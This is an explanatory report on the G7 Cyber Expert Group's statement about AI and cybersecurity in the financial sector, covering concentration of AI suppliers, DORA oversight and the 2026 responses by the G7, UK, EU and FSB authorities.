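Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance of an AI outage in a given month. In one case, each bank has its own provider and the providers fail independently. In the other, all ten share one provider.

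| | Ten independent providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks with an outage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank has an outage | About 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten have an outage together | 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Each bank faces the same risk whether or not other banks use its provider, so it has little reason to pay more for an unusual one. But the public is affected differently. If one bank can't process payments, its customers may have an account or card elsewhere, whereas if ten banks can't at the same time, many people have no alternative. Concentration therefore concerns financial authorities as well as each bank.

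The illustration exaggerates the benefit of having many providers, because real providers are not fully independent. For instance, two AI developers may rent computers from the same cloud company. A large shared provider may also be more reliable than ten small ones. If its chance of an outage were only 0.1%, the banks would have a tenth as many outages on average, but each outage would still affect all of them at once.

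The damage also depends on what the AI does and how easily the bank can replace it (the CEG calls this substitutability). If an AI system that summarises security alerts fails, analysts can read the alerts themselves, though more slowly. If fraud screening fails, the bank must either delay payments or let them through unchecked. A second supplier helps only if the bank has already connected and tested that supplier's model, since the same instructions can produce different results on another model.

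In June 2026, a provider suspended Europe's access to two advanced AI models because of a US export-control directive. The Brussels Times reports this from an account by Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank. The provider restored access to the general-use model weeks later, but only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the other. A European bank with a second American supplier would have coped with this directive, but perhaps not with a broader one.

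Good data on concentration in AI supply are scarce. Lagarde said that Europe relies on a small number of frontier models, developed mainly in the United States and China, but gave no market shares. The best recent figure covers technology suppliers of every kind and comes from the first annual review of incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The review found that third parties caused a third of information and communications technology (ICT) failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), but it doesn't show how many banks depend on the same AI developer.

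### How DORA oversees critical providers

DORA lets the EU supervise some suppliers directly. Financial institutions must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the three European supervisory authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) use these registers to find the suppliers that matter most. They consider a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily institutions could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A supplier can argue its case before the authorities make a final decision.

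In November 2025, the authorities named the first 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information from a provider, inspect it and issue recommendations, and DORA allows financial penalties in some circumstances. Banks remain responsible for managing supplier risks, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Clancy and Pielichata reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026) that regulators' control over American cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

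OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but officials set no timetable.

A bank may also use a developer's model through another company's software, so it may depend on that developer more than its direct contracts show. Oversight of the large cloud companies may help somewhat, since they sell access to other developers' models. But inspecting a cloud company's data centres reveals little about how a developer trained its model or whether someone poisoned the training data.

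## What does the statement ask for, and what has been done since?

The CEG's practical advice is little more than a page long, so readers have to work out for themselves what counts as a good answer to each of its seven questions.

### The seven questions at an imaginary bank

Suppose a mid-sized bank has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and answers questions about payments, such as whether the rent has gone out. The assistant can look up accounts but can't move money, and it runs on an outside provider's model. The table paraphrases the G7 Cyber Expert Group's questions and shows what this bank would check in response to each.

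| Topic | The CEG's question | What the bank would check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does oversight keep up with new AI risks? | Who approved the assistant, who can switch it off, and who reviews it when the provider updates the model |
| Secure design | Do AI systems follow secure-by-design principles, with security built in from the start? | Whether the assistant can open only the sender's accounts |
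| Data lineage | Does the institution vet its data sources and track where data came from? | Which documents the assistant uses for its answers, and who can edit them |
| Logging | Does someone record and review anomalies and unusual cases? | Whether the logs link each email to the accounts the assistant opened and the reply it sent |
| Identity | Can systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud? | Whether a familiar email address is enough to obtain account details |
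| Incident response | Do plans cover AI-enhanced attacks and AI-specific incidents? | How staff would disable the assistant, trace affected customers and answer emails by hand |
| Skills | How will the institution get enough expertise to evaluate and monitor AI? | Whether anyone at the bank can test the assistant for prompt injection |

These checks could reveal problems. For example, limiting the assistant to the sender's accounts limits the damage from prompt injection, but it doesn't help if the bank recognises senders by email address alone. A criminal who forges a customer's address can ask for that customer's balance without any prompt injection. A bank would probably notice this if it took both the design and identity questions seriously.

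The statement gives the bank little help on other points. Suppose the bank wants to let the assistant cancel payments too. The CEG warns that weak human oversight may delay the detection of incidents, but none of its questions covers which actions need a person's approval. It also gives no advice on how long to keep logs. Logs containing five years of customer emails would help investigators but would also be a valuable target for thieves.

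The largest gap is that none of the seven questions mentions suppliers, although the CEG warns on the same page about dependence on AI providers. The bank can vet its own documents, but it probably can't find out exactly what data its outside provider used to train the model. It also needs to know how much notice it would get if the provider withdrew the model. The bank would have to look for advice in the CEG's 2022 paper on suppliers or, in the EU, in DORA.

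The statement's eleven references fill some of the gaps. They are of several kinds:

- catalogues of known attacks on AI, from the US standards agency NIST and the non-profit organisation MITRE
- security guides from British, American and French government agencies and from OWASP, a non-profit group for software security
- general frameworks for managing AI risk, such as NIST's framework and the OECD's principles
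- the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for developers of general-purpose models
- a report on new technologies and money laundering by the Financial Action Task Force, the global standard-setter in that field

The catalogues would probably help the imaginary bank most, because its staff could try the listed attacks on the assistant. However, the CEG doesn't match the references to its questions or suggest where to start. Only the money-laundering report is specifically about finance.

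### Suggestions for authorities and next steps

The CEG suggests that financial authorities:

- improve their own understanding of AI-specific cyber risks
- encourage strong governance and the involvement of senior leaders
- talk to technology firms, academics and the financial industry about what AI can do
- add AI to their existing processes for managing risk

As next steps, the CEG encourages "financial sector stakeholders", both institutions and authorities, to explore AI for cyber defence, update their risk frameworks, work with technology firms and academics on research and policy, and promote dialogue between the public and private sectors. The last two largely repeat its advice to authorities.

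None of the next steps is a task for the CEG. The group says it "remains committed to advancing dialogue across G7 jurisdictions", but it doesn't promise another paper, a survey of banks or a review of whether anyone followed its advice.

### Is the advice too vague?

The statement sets no deadlines, thresholds or measures, and it names no one responsible for acting on it. A sceptic could object that a bank can't fail such a test. The imaginary bank could answer "yes" to most of the questions after a single meeting without its directors or its supervisor knowing whether its AI assistant was safe.

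One defence of the statement is that the CEG claims only to raise awareness. It also has to write for the EU and seven countries with different laws. A deadline means little unless some authority can enforce it, and the CEG can't. A threshold that suits a large American bank might make no sense for a small Italian insurer. The law firm BCLP also read the statement as modest in aim. In *G7 statement on AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), it told clients that the statement set no regulatory expectations but offered "timely insights".

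This reply is convincing about deadlines and penalties but less so about detail, because a question can be precise without imposing a rule. For example, the CEG could have asked how many days an institution takes to install an urgent patch on internet-facing systems. Every bank in the G7 could answer that, and its directors could compare the figure with last year's. None of the seven questions mentions patching. The CEG could also have given its own members a task, such as reporting back after a year, since they are the authorities it was advising.

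Broad questions have an advantage, though, because more detailed advice from September 2025 would probably have needed revision by the following spring. The CEG's question about updating incident response plans is still a good one, even though its description of how AI helps attackers write exploits was out of date within seven months.

### What the G7 did in 2026

The CEG finished another cross-border exercise on 18 May 2026. It simulated a large-scale cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions and tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops, according to the US Treasury (2026). The group also adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often. It didn't say in its announcement whether the simulated attackers used AI.

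The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris at the same time. In paragraph 21 of their 19 May communiqué, they reported that the CEG was making "additional efforts to map cybersecurity risks and opportunities" related to AI and would, where appropriate, improve information sharing and identify best practices. They said this work responded to recent developments in frontier AI and would draw on "past work". They set no deadline and did not promise to publish the results.

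The leaders addressed the subject at their summit in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). They also said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

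Access to the models was more contentious. The week before the summit, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security. The leaders therefore discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. The CEG's statement had advised institutions to explore AI for defence, but it hadn't considered that a foreign government might stop them from using a model.

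Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, was negotiating with the United States to get access for major Japanese financial institutions. She expected advanced models to find more flaws than banks could fix at once. In Adnkronos' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026), she said banks therefore "need to decide the order of priority for fixing their systems" and that the G7 would discuss criteria for doing so. Such criteria would be much more useful to a bank than the CEG's general question about governance.

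In October, the ministers and governors met in Bangkok. Katayama told reporters afterwards that they had approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI, in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis. Their deputies had discussed the idea earlier. According to Colliander, a Japanese finance ministry official said that authorities would use the results to test their procedures and revise their crisis manuals, and that private institutions might take part in some scenarios.

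In its official account, France, which held the presidency, said only that the ministers had "discussed" the effect of frontier models on cyber risk and ways to strengthen collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* described this as partly confirming press reports about the exercises. The day after Katayama's remarks, officials had still not announced a date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

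By early December 2026, there was no clear report that an exercise had taken place, and it was unclear whether the CEG had finished or published its mapping of AI risks. The United States may well inherit both tasks, as it is due to take over the G7 presidency from France. That could make the question of access to the models harder to avoid, because the country leading the discussions would also be restricting that access.

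### More specific action by other authorities

The British authorities acted a few days before the Paris meeting. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and HM Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. Like the CEG's text, it isn't meant to create new expectations. But the FCA and its partners say what firms "should" do, whereas the CEG only lists what they "may consider". For instance, firms should be able to:

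- fix flaws more quickly, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate
- identify and monitor outside software in their networks, including open-source software
- take account of old systems that no longer receive support when they decide on investments
- recover quickly from disruption

The authorities also advise firms to consider whether they have suitable insurance. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) calls the text "a clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. This weakens the argument that the CEG's text had to be vague because it wasn't binding. However, the British authorities had only one legal system to consider, and they knew what Mythos Preview could do.

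In the EU, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. It raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains why a surge in newly discovered software flaws could be dangerous even if software companies fix them. If too many urgent patches arrive together, a bank must either leave some flaws open for longer or test the patches less and risk an outage. The warning also describes how unequal access to the best models could divide the EU's financial market, because institutions or countries without them will be easier to attack.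 A "trusted partners" scheme limited to a few large banks would have this effect.

The most demanding text came from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to their chief executives on 7 July. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), she told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. Supervisors will discuss each plan with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

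The letter has most of what the CEG's statement lacks, including a deadline and named owners, though it doesn't specify how fast a bank must patch. The ECB can ask for this because it supervises the banks and can rely on DORA's binding rules. To give banks time for the work, it also postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. This is sensible because the staff who fill in such questionnaires may also have to fix the flaws.

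If the ECB directly supervised the imaginary bank, it would have to deal with several points that the CEG's questions don't cover. Buch asks banks to list their software, including third-party and open-source components, and to protect internet-facing systems first. Banks should also check whether their suppliers are ready to patch faster, and their contracts should reflect the need for urgent changes. The bank would therefore have to examine the email system and the provider's service as well as the assistant.

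In August, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a larger group of major economies than the G7. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Bailey called on governments to support the safe release and deployment of AI models "as a priority" (FSB, 2026). This goes beyond cybersecurity at banks because it concerns what AI developers may release. Seers reported for Reuters that, according to Bailey's letter, many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

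Bailey also stressed the ability to restore critical systems from "bare metal" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). This means rebuilding them on empty machines, without any software that an attacker may have altered. Preparing for this is slow and expensive, and it makes sense mainly if one expects some attacks to succeed.

In June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden had asked whether the rules should require key firms to be able to do this. In *Agents of change*, she also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. By October, she was saying that banks need bare-metal recovery, according to a Reuters report that Colliander cites. The CEG asks whether incident response plans are up to date, but not whether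 a bank could rebuild its core systems after a successful attack.

### Did the statement or the new models prompt this?

Most of the 2026 measures seem to be responses to the new models. The British statement came 38 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the G7 communiqué 42 days after. By then, the CEG's statement was about eight months old. Katayama also named Mythos when she explained why the ministers had agreed to exchange more information, according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

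The CEG's mapping has the clearest link to the statement. The "past work" in the communiqué very probably includes the statement, since it is the only paper on AI among the recent CEG publications that the Bank of Canada (2026) listed that month. So the group may have started from the statement, although it returned to the subject because of the new models.

The 2026 cross-border exercise has a different origin. The CEG based it on lessons from a similar exercise in 2024, held before the group wrote about AI. The tabletop exercises on frontier AI also fit this older practice of rehearsing crises, although their subject is new.

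There is little sign that the statement shaped the British and European measures. The British authorities refer firms to national guidance. Buch lists 13 sources of guidance for banks, including the British joint statement and advice from Singapore and Australia, but not the CEG's statement. The omission is significant because the ECB takes part in the G7's work and certainly knew of the text, though the ECB may have wanted practical advice written after Mythos Preview appeared. Officials who worked on the CEG's statement may still have been better prepared for the events of 2026, but the public documents don't show whether they were.
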